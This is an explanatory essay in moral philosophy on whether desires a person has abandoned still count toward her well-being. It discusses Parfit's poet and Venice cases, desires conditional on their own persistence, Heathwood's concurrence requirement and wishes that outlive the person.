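# Conditional Preferences and Whether Abandoned Desires Still Count Toward a Person's Good

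## What changing desires do to desire-based accounts of a person's good

People often stop wanting things they once wanted very much. Derek Parfit gives a first-person example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). From the age of 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. He no longer wants to write poems because his interests have changed, though he has not come to think less of poetry. Would writing poems now make his life better because it would fulfil his old desire, or does that desire no longer affect how well his life goes?

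Whether abandoned desires still count toward a person's good depends on what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Philosophers call this well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains as what is good for a person ultimately, rather than as a means to something else. Well-being differs from moral goodness. Giving money to charity may be morally good whether or not it makes the giver better off. We can assess a person's well-being at a given time or over her whole life.

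Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families, which Chris Heathwood calls the orthodox division in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils her desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge, friendship or the development of one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them. The families overlap, since all three can count happiness as part of a good life. Desire theorists can do so because people want to be happy.

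### What it takes to fulfil a desire

The desire-fulfilment theory is the view that a person's life goes better the more her desires are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Parfit imagines that his strongest desire is to solve a scientific problem, and that he wrongly believes he has solved it. A hedonist would say that the mistake does not make him worse off as long as he never finds out, since knowing and falsely believing feel the same. A desire theorist would say that he is worse off, because he wanted to solve the problem and has not.

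Robert Nozick's "experience machine" shows the same difference. The machine would give a person whatever experiences she most valued, such as writing a great novel, and she would never learn that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in. Desire theorists can explain this by saying that she wanted to write a novel, and on the machine she wouldn't write one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists preferred this kind of theory for another reason. Pleasure is hard to measure, but people's choices give evidence of which things they want more than others, and economists can rank those preferences.

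*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) reports that most desire theorists agree that fulfilling a stronger desire does a person more good. They agree less about whether the desire's duration also matters. Parfit thinks it plausible that a person's strongest desire over fifty years counts for more than her strongest desire over five minutes, but he finds the answer unclear for weak desires. Theorists also usually exclude desires for things wanted only as a means. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. If she cancels the trip and it snows anyway, the snow does her no good. This restriction excludes many abandoned desires. Someone who wanted a car only to get to work may stop wanting it when she moves next door to the office, but she has lost nothing that she wanted for its own sake.

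It is harder to say which of the remaining desires count. Parfit describes meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. If every desire counts, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. He therefore proposes a narrower version of the theory, the Success Theory, on which only a person's desires about her own life count.

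In the 1984 printing of that example, Parfit has forgotten the meeting by the time of the cure, so his desire is presumably gone as well as being about somebody else. A reader who agrees that the recovery does Parfit no good might be reacting to either fact. The 1987 reprint, which Heathwood quotes in his guide, says only that the cure happens without Parfit's knowledge. That version is a cleaner test of whether desires about other people's lives count, because it doesn't suggest that the desire has lapsed.

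The boundary between desires about one's own life and other desires is not always obvious. Parfit imagines an exile who can never learn what becomes of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, a Success Theorist should not count this against the exile's life, however much he wanted the child to live. If the children's lives fail partly because of mistakes he made in raising them, she should count it, since he wanted to be a successful parent and was not one. Parfit admits that the boundary is blurred but does not think this an objection, because he sees no reason why it should always be clear what would be best for someone. Heathwood thinks the boundary is in the wrong place, because many people want their team to win as intensely as they want anything for themselves, and a win seems a good thing in their lives.

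The Success Theory counts only a person's desires about their own life. Wherever one draws that line, the poet's wish still counts, since it was about his own life if any wish is. The Success Theorist therefore still has to decide whether it matters that a person has stopped having a desire.

### Why change makes trouble for the theory

Desire-based accounts face a difficulty because a desire and its object can come at different times. Nobody can now improve the experiences Parfit had at fifteen, so a hedonist who measures his past by its pleasures must say that it can no longer be made better. But Parfit could still write the poems he wanted to write at fifteen. An objective list theorist might say that writing good poems would benefit him because the activity is worthwhile, and that his boyhood wish would add nothing. A desire theorist measures his good by his desires, so she needs some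 view about whether the desires he no longer has still count.

Krister Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, points out that the problem extends beyond desire theories to any view on which a person's good depends even partly on her attitudes, whether these are desires, emotions or judgements of value. He also lists many ordinary events that change what people care about, including choosing a career, becoming a parent, falling ill, moving to a new country, converting to a religion and growing old. Some of these changes are chosen, some are imposed by others, and some just happen.

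Bykvist takes his main illustration from Thomas Nagel. When you were young, you favoured your adventurous life over the quiet one you expected to have in old age. Now that you are old, you favour the quiet life. One might say that which period is better for you depends on when you ask, since youth was better by the standards of youth and old age is better by the standards of old age. Bykvist regards this as a big drawback, because it leaves no settled answer to whether your life has improved or declined. A theory of well-being ought to supply a standard for judging a life, but here the standard changes as the life does.

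The American philosopher Richard Brandt defended a desire theory in 1979, but by 1982 he had come to think that changing desires were its "fundamental difficulty", and he gave the theory up. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) uses a pair of cases to show that the two simplest ways of dealing with changing desires both go wrong. Suppose a man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life. A week before the party his tastes change, and he now wants easy listening. If every desire counts equally whenever he has it, decades of wanting rock and roll seem to outweigh one week of wanting easy listening, and his friends do him the most good by hiring the rock band. Heathwood thinks this is mistaken because it suggests that we should force on people things they no longer want.

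Suppose someone wants pushpin (an old children's game) today and will want poetry every day after that for the rest of her life. If only present desires counted toward her good, a friend who could give her one or the other permanently would have to choose pushpin, which is plainly the worse gift. At least in these examples, future desires seem to matter and past ones seem not to. A desire theorist who accepts both verdicts has to find a reason for treating the past differently from the future.

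Some dropped desires raise no such puzzle, because the person wanted the thing only on condition that she would still want it when the time came. The desire for the birthday music may well be conditional in this way. The poet, however, wanted to be a poet even if he later lost the desire.

*Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (Atus Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) examines the charge that desire theories give the wrong value to fleeting desires, to long-standing ones, and to changes in a desire's strength. In *Hidden Desires*, Xiang Yu defends the desire theory and addresses the complaint that it makes a person's existing desires too easy to replace. If a person's good depends only on how much she wants something and whether she gets it, then self-interest seems to give her no reason to satisfy a desire she has rather than swap it for an equally strong one and satisfy that. But most people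 do not regard their central ambitions as exchangeable in this way.

### Why better-informed desires can change too

Desire theorists often reply to awkward cases by appealing to the desires people would have if they knew more, instead of the desires they actually have. They also have an independent reason to do this. In one of Heathwood's examples, he is dying for a slice of cherry pie but does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating the pie would be bad for him, and he would probably stop wanting it if he knew about the allergy. An informed-desire theorist therefore looks to what a person would want if she were fully informed. If these desires stayed the same throughout a person's life, they would provide the fixed standard that actual desires do not.

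Bykvist denies that a person's desires would stay the same if she were informed and rational. He considers the best-known account, by the economist John Harsanyi, on which the desires that matter are those a person would have if she knew all the relevant empirical facts and reasoned rationally. What she would want under those conditions still depends on her psychological make-up and on what kind of person she is, and these can change. Even if the young poet and the older man both knew exactly how poets live and what they earn, they may still want different things, and neither need have made a mistake. Heathwood also sees nothing incoherent in a fully informed person changing what she wants for its own sake.

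A theorist could make ideal desires stable by defining them as the desires a person would have if she cared only about certain valuable things, and exactly as much as their value warrants. Such desires could not change, because the value of those things fixes them. Bykvist objects that the attitudes then become an "idle wheel". Friendship, for example, would be good for her because it is valuable, and her wanting it would merely follow from that. The resulting view is an objective list theory. There may be good grounds for holding such a theory, but it can hardly rescue the view that our good depends on what we want.

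Idealising desires raises another problem, which the philosopher James Griffin illustrated with caviar. He might like caviar if he had educated his palate, but he has not, so giving it to him now would not benefit him.

Counting only informed desires still removes part of the problem. When a person gives up a wish because she learns a fact, as the man with the allergy gives up the pie, her informed desire was the same all along, so there is no conflict. The remaining changes are those in the person herself, and they include most of the events on Bykvist's list.

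### Benefit, reasons and the claims of others

The poet's case raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether fulfilling the old desire would make his life better. The second is whether he now has any reason to fulfil it. The third is whether someone else, such as a friend, a doctor or an AI assistant acting on his behalf, is permitted or required to help fulfil it.

Parfit raises the questions of benefit and of reasons together but treats them as distinct. What he calls the Self-interest Theory connects them by claiming that each person has most reason to do whatever would make her own life go best. Anyone who accepts this claim and thinks that writing the poems would make the man's life better must conclude that he has a reason to write them. Parfit rejects the claim. Heathwood's guide likewise notes that a theory of self-interest does not, by itself, directly imply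 anything about what it is rational to do. So one can hold that the man's life would go slightly better if he wrote the poems, yet deny that he is making a mistake by not writing them. One can also hold that he owes something to the boy he was, even though writing the poems would do him no good.

Philosophers use "prudence" to mean choosing with a view to what is best for oneself over one's life. It is often paired with temporal neutrality, the principle that a desire or benefit counts equally whenever it occurs. A toothache next year matters as much as an equally bad one tomorrow, although a prudent person can allow for any added uncertainty. Applied to desires, the principle seems to imply that the poet's old wish still counts today, which Parfit thinks most of us would find hard to believe. A person can be neutral about benefits and still resist this conclusion by holding that fulfilling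 a lost desire is no benefit at all. Whether she is entitled to hold this is a question about well-being that temporal neutrality alone does not settle.

Theories of well-being have no direct moral implications, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and someone could hold very demanding views about what is good for people while forbidding all interference with how they live. Parfit says that we may think it wrong to override what a person now wants and force him to do what would be best for him, but that the wrong lies in infringing the person's autonomy, his authority to run his own life. It does not show that the person's present desires count for more in working out what would be best for him. Parfit thinks every part of the person's life should have equal weight in that calculation.

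In the birthday party example, Heathwood objects to forcing rock and roll on a man who no longer wants it, and concludes that the old desire does not contribute to the man's good. Someone who draws on Parfit's remark could share the objection but reject the conclusion. Perhaps the music would do the man some good, even though his friends would wrong him by overruling him.

Many people follow the wishes of the dead about what should happen to their remains, but Heathwood thinks it is not obvious that they do so to benefit the dead. They may be keeping a promise or showing respect.

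One way to test what lies behind a judgement about such cases is to remove the interference. Suppose the caterer mixes up two bookings and a rock band arrives by accident, so nobody has overruled anyone. The man will have an evening of music he dislikes. If his old wish for a rock band counts toward his good, its fulfilment is a benefit to weigh against the unpleasant evening, and if it does not, there is no such benefit.

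## Desires that apply only while they last

The man who stops liking rock music a week before his fiftieth birthday probably loses nothing, by his own standards, if the band plays something else, because he wanted the music on the assumption that he would still like it. Parfit describes such desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". In his example, Parfit now wants to swim when the Moon rises, but perhaps only if he still wants to when it does. If he would rather stay indoors by then, he can ignore the earlier desire, and he thinks this is obvious. The condition is implicit because a person who suggests an evening swim does not usually add "provided I still feel like it".

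Parfit also explains why many desires work like this. We want many things because we expect that getting them would satisfy us, or that missing them would distress us. Once we have lost the desire, he says, neither will happen, so it is natural to want the thing only on condition that the desire lasts. He claims this for many such desires, but not all. A woman who knows that she always loses heart at the water's edge but enjoys the swim once she is in may want to go in tonight even if she no longer feels like it by then.

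Parfit contrasts the swim with an earlier version of his case of the stranger. He meets a woman on a train who describes her life's ambitions and her hopes and fears about achieving them. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again and that his desire will not last. If his desire applied only while it lasted, it would cover the next few days at most, but he wants her to succeed in things that may take decades.

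Parfit's clearest examples are wishes about what happens after one's own death. He does not believe in an afterlife, so he expects to have no desires then. If his wishes about that time were conditional on his still having them, he would believe that the condition could not be met. Yet people who expect death to be the end of them have such wishes and write wills to carry them out.

### Fulfilled, frustrated or cancelled

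Philosophers usually treat a desire as a relation between a person and a proposition, which is a claim that can be true or false. The desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is false. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, reconstructs an argument by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley that this standard view is wrong about desires that lapse. Suppose Tom wants to eat, loses the desire, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. The standard view implies that eating satisfies his earlier desire. If he goes to bed without eating instead, it implies that the desire is frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley think both verdicts are plainly wrong.

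"Desires" (2008) concludes that a desire can be cancelled as well as fulfilled or frustrated, and compares such desires to conditional bets. If you bet on a horse provided that the track is dry, and it rains, the bet is off and you neither win nor lose. The article therefore proposes that a desire has an object, which is what the person wants, and a condition on which she wants it. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled. An unconditional desire also has a condition, but one that holds whatever happens. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who summarises this view in the blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), gives the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Nothing that happens at Christmas could fulfil or frustrate this desire.

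To try to avoid this extra structure, some philosophers have defended versions of the idea that the condition is part of the desire's object. The table shows how this works for a woman who wants in the afternoon to swim at moonrise, on three ways of spelling out what she wants.

| What she wants | She still wants to swim, and swims | She still wants to swim, and doesn't | She no longer wants to swim |
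|---|---|---|---|
| That, if she still wants to, she swims | Fulfilled | Frustrated | Fulfilled |
| That she still wants to, and swims | Fulfilled | Frustrated | Frustrated |
| That she swims, on condition that she still wants to | Fulfilled | Frustrated | Cancelled |

If she wants the whole "if" sentence to be true, she gets what she wants merely by losing interest, because logicians usually count such a sentence as true when its "if" part is false. She could then fulfil any desire of this kind by taking a pill that removed it, and a desire theorist would have to call this a benefit. If she wants both to keep the desire and to swim, losing interest is itself a misfortune. Only the last row matches what most people think about the swim.

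Some desires do have the joint form. Someone in a class gave Chappell the example of wanting tea on condition that there is sugar. He replied that this is more plausibly a desire for tea with sugar, which a lack of sugar thwarts. His test is whether going without is in some way bad from the person's own point of view. He also describes the obvious way to calculate someone's good, in which a fulfilled desire counts for her, a frustrated one counts against her, and a cancelled one does not count. If the swimmer's desire has a strength of 5, the three outcomes are worth +5, −5 and 0.

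A desire can depend on a condition that has nothing to do with the desire itself. Suppose a woman wants an umbrella if it rains. If the day stays dry, her desire is cancelled although nothing about her has changed. If it rains but she has come to enjoy getting wet, her earlier desire still applies even though she has lost it, provided that rain was her only condition. She probably also assumed that she would still want to stay dry, but that is a separate condition.

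People also want umbrellas mostly to stay dry, and a person can stop wanting a means while still wanting the end. The swimmer who decides to stay indoors, by contrast, has stopped wanting something she wanted for its own sake.

A desire does not lapse when it gives way to a stronger one. McDaniel and Bradley originally claimed that an ordinary desire, such as the desire that Bob be happy, holds only on the condition that satisfying it would not have terrible consequences like a billion deaths. Chappell objected that he would still want Bob to be happy, and would lament Bob's unhappiness, but would want even more to prevent the deaths. Bradley replied in a comment that Chappell's description seemed better. The difference matters whenever someone turns down something she used to ask for. A woman who gives up a holiday to look after her father may want the holiday as much as ever. Missing it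 then makes her worse off, though perhaps not by much, whereas a swimmer whose desire to swim has lapsed loses nothing by staying indoors.

Chappell also asks how a conditional desire differs from a preference about a hypothetical situation. If you are going to be stuck with a craving for chocolate, you would presumably prefer to have some, but it does not follow that you now desire chocolate, even conditionally. Bradley answers that a desire is "warmer" than a preference, with more pull, like an urge. Preferences can also come from aversions or judgements of value. This distinction is vague, but it suggests some caution about asking people what they would want in circumstances they have never thought about, since they may answer with a preference formed on the spot.

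Shaw doubts that cases of lapsed desire require the two-part account. If Tom wants to eat on condition that he still has this very desire, then the desire mentioned in the condition is itself conditional, and a full statement would have to include its condition too. McDaniel and Bradley recognise the difficulty and offer a more complicated analysis. Shaw suggests, more simply, that "satisfied" has more than one meaning. It can mean that what the person wanted came true. With appetites, it can also mean that the desire ended in the normal way, as hunger ends through eating. Tom did eat, so his desire was satisfied in the first sense, but his hunger had gone before he ate, so eating could not end it. On Shaw's view, the apparent contradiction comes from confusing these two meanings.

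Shaw may be right about the word, but the question for a theory of well-being is still whether the meal benefited Tom because of the desire he had lost. It seems clear that it did not, and "cancelled" is a convenient label for that verdict even if we keep the standard view of desire.

Shaw also worries that the contrast between the swim and Parfit's other examples may be empty. If we define the swimmer's kind of desire as a desire for something that one wants only as long as one has the desire, then every desire qualifies, because nobody wants a thing at a time when she has no desire for it. Shaw thinks the contrast is better drawn in terms of reasons. Once the swimmer no longer wants to swim, her past desire gives nobody any reason to get her into the water. But if Alice wanted a certain David Bowie song at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it even though she no longer wants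 anything.

Drawn that way, the contrast cannot explain why some past desires give no reasons, because it only restates that they don't. It is better to ask whether the person, while she still has the desire, wants the thing even in a future where she has stopped caring about it. This question is not trivial, since the swimmer and Alice would answer it differently.

### Would I want it even if I stopped wanting it?

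Parfit asks himself whether he would want his long-standing wish to help save Venice fulfilled even if he no longer had it, and answers yes. For some other desires, the answer is just as clearly no. A man who books a table for Friday because he is looking forward to the lamb surely does not want to eat it if he has no appetite for it that day. He may still want to go because he has promised to meet a friend, but that is a separate desire.

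The question is harder to answer for career wishes, because most children have not considered that they might lose them. Parfit had, so he could answer yes about his boyhood wish to be a poet. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), another of Chappell's posts, reports a suggestion by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman that a child's wish to be a firefighter is unconditional. It can look conditional on still wanting the job as an adult, but Harman suggests that the child just didn't think it through. Chappell prefers to treat the wish as conditional, because this neatly explains why someone who grows up to be an accountant instead has not lost out.

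Chappell's reason is weak if the aim is to find out which abandoned desires affect a person's good. It starts from the verdict that the accountant has lost nothing and infers what the child must have wanted. Someone who doubted the verdict could instead start from what the child wanted and infer that the accountant has lost something. There often seems to be no fact about whether the child's wish included the condition. Her answer, if we asked her, might also depend on how we put the question. She might say she would not want to be a firefighter if she had found something she liked better, but would if she had merely become frightened of ladders. Her wish would then be conditional on how she came to lose it, which a plain yes or no to Parfit's question would miss.

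People who hold an ideal, such as honesty, usually want to live up to it even if they later stop caring about it. If someone who wants to be honest imagines herself at sixty as a comfortable liar who no longer minds, she is likely to think that not minding makes things worse. But she might accept some limits. For example, if she came to see some of her frankness as cruelty, she might not want to be held to that ideal.

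A nun's desire to keep her vow for life presupposes that the God to whom she made it exists, much as the child's Christmas wish presupposes Santa. Without this presupposition, a religious vow would be a still clearer case, because a vow is meant to bind a person even when she would rather not keep it. Suppose that the nun loses her faith at forty. She will then think that the condition never held, so her desire was cancelled from the start. Her younger self would have said that the condition holds and that a loss of faith is exactly the kind of trial she made the vow for. They disagree about whether God exists, which neither can settle by consulting her own desires. Whether the vow still binds her is a separate question.

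People also revise their answers when they look back. At twenty a man says he wants to be a doctor whatever happens. At fifty, having left medicine, he says he only ever wanted it because he expected to love it. He may now understand his younger self better than he did then, or he may be making his past seem to fit his later choices. Parfit's question is about what he wanted at twenty, so what he says at fifty is just evidence about it. Often there is no other evidence, and he would find one answer more comfortable than the other.

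### The concurrence requirement

Some desire theorists would make most of this sorting unnecessary. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, adopts a concurrence requirement, on which fulfilling a desire benefits a person only if she has the desire while its object obtains. Someone who wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when he no longer wants it, does not benefit from that desire's fulfillment. The requirement resembles the swimmer's condition, but it is part of the theory rather than part of what a person wants, so it applies even to someone who insists that she wants a thing no matter how she later feels.

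The requirement also changes how the theory measures a benefit. For Heathwood, the benefit depends on how strongly someone wants a thing while she has it and how long the wanting and the having overlap, not on how long she wanted it beforehand. Suppose a woman gets a house by the sea after wanting one for thirty years. She wants it with a strength of 4 for two years, and then with a strength of 1 for three more. If we multiply strength by years, the house is worth 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11 to her. It would also be worth 11 to someone who first wanted such a house a week before getting it and then felt the same way about it. If the thirty years count at all, they count against the first woman, as years of wanting something she lacked.

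The most familiar argument for the requirement comes from the cases that led Brandt to give up the desire theory. One of his examples is a childhood wish for a roller-coaster ride. Suppose a six-year-old boy decides that he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but by fifty he hates roller coasters. It is hard to believe that his family would benefit him by making him ride one.

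In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood argues that concurrence also explains why future desires seem to matter. The person who wants pushpin today and poetry ever after does better with poetry, because on each later day she will have what she wants on that day. This answer is more principled than ignoring past desires, because the requirement discounts only desires that do not overlap in time with their objects. A past desire that was fulfilled while the person had it made her life better then and still counts in the total, whereas a future desire for something that will be over before the desire begins does not count. A desire theorist can therefore accept the verdicts in both of Heathwood's cases without claiming that it matters in itself whether a desire is past or future.

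The concurrence requirement also helps with things that disappoint us when we get them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called these "Dead Sea apples" and proposed dealing with them by counting only the desires of a fully informed person. Heathwood replies that concurrence deals with them more simply. A man might see a late-night advertisement for a vacuum-powered haircutting machine and badly want one. By the time it arrives he probably no longer wants it, so getting it does him no good. If he is glad to see it and stays pleased with it, Heathwood accepts that he is better off, however the desire arose.

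Bykvist appeals to the more general idea that what is good for a person must resonate with her, meaning that it must engage her or matter to her and must not alienate her. He takes this to mean that a period of her life is good for her only if she favours it during that period, and he quotes Ben Bradley's remark that the thing "must also obtain at that time". Bykvist thinks it would be odd to claim that a time resonates with you if it leaves you cold while you live through it. This is a good reason to deny that the roller coaster makes the man's fiftieth birthday a better day for him, but it does not obviously rule out that fulfilling the old wish improves his life in some other way.

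Some of this debate's vocabulary comes from R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981). Now-for-now preferences are present preferences about the present, then-for-then preferences are later preferences about that later time, and now-for-then preferences are present preferences about a later time. Hare's principle of prudence requires a person to satisfy the first two kinds as far as possible and leaves out the third. The boy's wish about his fiftieth birthday is a now-for-then preference, so the principle excludes it and counts the man's preferences on the day.

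But in most of the cases that make concurrence attractive, the person would have answered no to Parfit's question. The birthday guest and the buyer of the haircutting machine presumably wanted these things only if they would go on wanting them. Their desires are cancelled, so we don't need concurrence to explain why fulfilling them does no good. To test concurrence, we need someone who wants the thing even if he changes. Suppose the six-year-old insists that he must ride the roller coaster at fifty, however much he hates it by then. Most of us would still deny that the ride benefits the man, which is some evidence for concurrence. But it may only show that we don't take seriously what a six-year-old thinks about being fifty. Better evidence would come from adults who understood what they wanted, and the most common examples are wishes about what happens after death.

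### Wishes that outlive the person

If fulfilling or frustrating a desire affects a person's good only while she has the desire, then nothing that happens after her death can benefit or harm her in this way, because the dead have no desires. If her children sell the farm she begged them to keep, her life was, on this view, exactly as good for her as if they had kept it.

Parfit notes that some desire theorists accept the opposite conclusion, that we act against the interests of the dead when we frustrate their unconditional wishes. Success Theorists would say so only about wishes that concern the person's own life. If a man merely hoped that Venice would survive, a flood that destroyed it after his death would not be bad for him. If he had spent fifty years trying to save it, the flood would mean that his life's work was in vain, and Success Theorists should say that his life went less well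 than we had believed. The flood would make it true that his work was always going to fail, without changing the past.

Parfit thinks both this claim and its denial are defensible. But he finds it hard to see why anyone would deny it, except on the hedonist's ground that an event cannot be bad for someone if it makes no difference to his experiences. Concurrence gives another reason to deny it. Its defender can agree that the deceived scientist is worse off, because he still wants to have solved his problem, but hold that the dead campaigner is not, because he no longer wants anything.

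One difficulty with this answer is that a small difference in timing can decide whether an event is bad for someone. Suppose that a flood destroys Venice the day before the campaigner dies, and that nobody tells him. He still wants the city to survive, so on the concurrence view its destruction is bad for him, though only for one day. If the flood comes just after his death, it is not bad for him at all. Yet in both cases his work fails completely and he never learns of it. A defender can reply that the line has to fall somewhere and that death is a reasonable place for it. That seems right about what benefits a person at a particular time, but it is less convincing about whether the man's life as a whole was a success.

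The American philosopher Mark Overvold reached a similar result in 1980 by restricting which desires count toward a person's good. As Heathwood explains in his guide to Parfit's appendix, Overvold counts only desires for states of affairs that can obtain at a time only if the person exists at that time. He proposed this to make sense of self-sacrifice, but it also excludes posthumous benefit. It excludes many desires of the living too, such as a father's desire that his daughter be happy, since she could be happy when he no longer exists. A theorist who adopts concurrence without Overvold's restriction can count that desire for as long as the father is alive to have it.

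In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood himself goes further than concurrence, arguing that a person benefits from wanting something and believing, at the same time, that she has it or will have it. On this view posthumous fulfilment is still worthless to her, but now-for-then desires do count. While the man who will turn fifty wants rock music at his party, he benefits from believing that there will be rock, and once his tastes change, he benefits from believing that there will be easy listening. A dying woman likewise benefits from trusting her executor, even if he is dishonest. But this view also implies that the scientist's false belief benefits him as much as a true one would. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a version that avoids this result, on which a person benefits only while she wants something, it obtains, and she is aware that her desire is satisfied.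 The deceived scientist then does not benefit, and neither does the woman whose funeral follows her wishes exactly.

### When the benefit comes

Heathwood admits that it is unclear whether a desire about another time can ever coincide with its object, as the concurrence requirement demands. At thirty, the man wants rock music at his fiftieth birthday party. If there is going to be rock music, it is already true when he is thirty that there will be. We might conclude that his desire and its object coincide even then, in which case the requirement would exclude almost nothing. To avoid this, its defenders have to say that the object obtains only on the evening when the band plays. But then, if you wake up today wanting yesterday's speech to have gone well, and didn't care while you were giving it, your desire can never coincide with its object, however well the speech went.

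Eden Lin avoids this consequence by treating desires about the past and the future differently. On his view, Asymmetrism, a satisfied desire about the past benefits you when you have the desire, and a satisfied desire about the future benefits you when the thing you wanted happens. As Forcehimes explains, Lin derives both claims from the principle that a state of affairs does not obtain until all the conditions necessary for it have been met. Your baby may one day have a child, but that does not make your baby a parent now. Similarly, in Lin's two cases, you cannot have a satisfied desire about yesterday's speech before you have the desire, or a satisfied desire about tomorrow's publication before it comes out.

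This is a neat account of when a benefit begins, but it fits badly with the reasons for discounting lost desires. For the man who once wanted rock music, it places the benefit on the evening when he would rather hear something else. For a will, it places the benefit at a time when nobody is there to receive it. So a theorist who adopts it still needs a separate reason to leave those desires out. In *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits*, Forcehimes objects that the view also gives implausible answers about how much a satisfied desire benefits someone. This could happen if a benefit grows with the time it lasts. A desire about the past would then be worth more the longer a person had it, while a desire about the future would be worth more the longer its object lasted, and it is not clear why the two should differ in this way.

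*Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* rejects the concurrence requirement and places the benefit in the past. If I want fame today and become famous tomorrow, after losing the desire, my fame improves my well-being during the time I wanted it. The argument starts from the point that we satisfy many of our desires over an interval and not at an instant. Placing the benefit in the past lets a desire theorist count posthumous wishes without supposing that anyone benefits while dead. On this view, the rock band at the party benefits the man as he was at thirty, when he wanted it, and not at fifty, when he dislikes the music.

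## Whether lost desires that were meant to last still count

Suppose that writing poems at forty would benefit the man who once wanted to be a poet, but only by improving his life at fifteen. He would still have to decide whether to spend his evenings writing them. Parfit's discussion of past desires is mainly about such decisions. He argues against the Self-interest Theory and contrasts it with the Present-aim Theory. On the simplest version of the Present-aim Theory, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires.

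A self-interest theorist says that a person can rationally ignore other people's desires because they are not hers. A present-aim theorist can add that a person can also rationally ignore desires that are not hers now, including those she will have next year. To resist this, the self-interest theorist has to hold that it matters a great deal who has a desire but not at all when they have it. Parfit tests that claim by asking about the desires people used to have.

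### Parfit's argument step by step

Parfit is addressing self-interest theorists who also accept the desire-fulfilment theory. Their commitments lead to an awkward conclusion:

1. A person has most reason to do what would be best for her.
2. What would be best for her is what would best fulfil her desires over her whole life.
3. It makes no difference to the weight of a desire when she has it.
4. Some of the desires she has lost were not conditional on their own persistence, and she can still fulfil them.
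5. So she has a reason to fulfil those desires although she no longer wants to, and this may sometimes be what she has most reason to do.

Parfit thinks most of us would find it hard to believe that these lost desires still count. A self-interest theorist who agrees may want to say that past desires do not count because they are past. But she then accepts that the timing of a desire can affect its weight, and she still has to explain why a person should give her future desires as much weight as her present ones. A person has neither her past nor her future desires now. Parfit thinks an explanation may be hard to find, but he does not claim that none exists.

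The argument depends on desires that a living person has lost and can still fulfil. The desire to swim at moonrise does not qualify, because it applied only while it lasted. The last wishes of the dead don't qualify either, since the dead cannot act on them. An old desire gets equal weight only if other things are equal, so a person may give it less because it was weak or because she regrets having had it.

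Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, considers whether anyone can fulfil a lost desire. One might argue that fulfilment is a relation between a desire and its object, and that nothing can stand in a relation to a desire that no longer exists. He answers that we understand well enough what it would be to fulfil a deathbed wish, or the wish of someone who wants to give money to Oxfam later on, even if selfishness has made him unwilling by then. His earlier wish is fulfilled if the money reaches Oxfam.

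### Fifty years of caring about Venice

In a second version of his Venice example, Parfit imagines that he also pays regularly into a Venice Preservation Fund during his fifty years of work. Throughout, his two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he be one of the people who save it. Neither desire is conditional on its own persistence. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. He has only a few years left to live, and he could spend the money on things he now wants. The question is whether he has any reason to keep paying into the fund.

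The old desires can outweigh the new ones, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that his two old desires each had a strength of 6 and lasted for fifty years, that his new passion brings two desires with strengths of 9 and 7, and that he will live for five more years. If only strength counted, the new desires would outweigh the old by 16 to 12. But if we also count duration by multiplying strength by years, the old desires score 6 × 50 + 6 × 50 = 600 and the new ones score 9 × 5 + 7 × 5 = 80. A self-interest theorist who counts both must then say that it would be worse for him, and irrational, to stop paying, although he has no desire to pay and never will again. His new desires would need a combined strength of 120 to match the old ones.

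These sums assume that his payments determine whether Venice survives. If they only improve its chances, and the money would certainly fulfil the new desires, then the old desires outweigh the new ones only if the payments raise the chance of fulfilling the old ones by more than about 13 percentage points (80 divided by 600). One donor's payments rarely make that much difference. His wish to be one of the city's saviours may not depend on further payments either, since after fifty years he will presumably count as one if other people finish the job. So few real donors would face Parfit's conclusion. But a theorist can't rely on this, because the whole project could depend on one donor.

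Counting years makes the result more dramatic, but the old desires have weight because of temporal neutrality. With the numbers above, a theorist who counts only strength can tell him to stop paying. But if the new desires had strengths of 6 and 5, the old ones would outweigh them by 12 to 11, and he would again have most reason to pay for something he doesn't care about.

### Losing a desire by changing one's mind

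A self-interest theorist could try to keep temporal neutrality and find another reason to ignore the old desires. Parfit suggests, on her behalf, that people often lose a desire because they change their minds about what is worth wanting. If the donor has decided that old buildings don't matter much, his earlier desire rested on a judgement he now rejects, and it seems reasonable for him to ignore it. This would also explain why we treat the wishes of the dead differently, since a person who dies has not thereby changed her mind.

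Parfit accepts that, in most cases, a person can rationally ignore a desire she lost in this way. But his point covers only desires that depend on value judgements or ideals, and people lose many simpler desires without revising any judgement. The donor may have lost interest in Venice because he became interested in something else, while still thinking the city as precious as ever.

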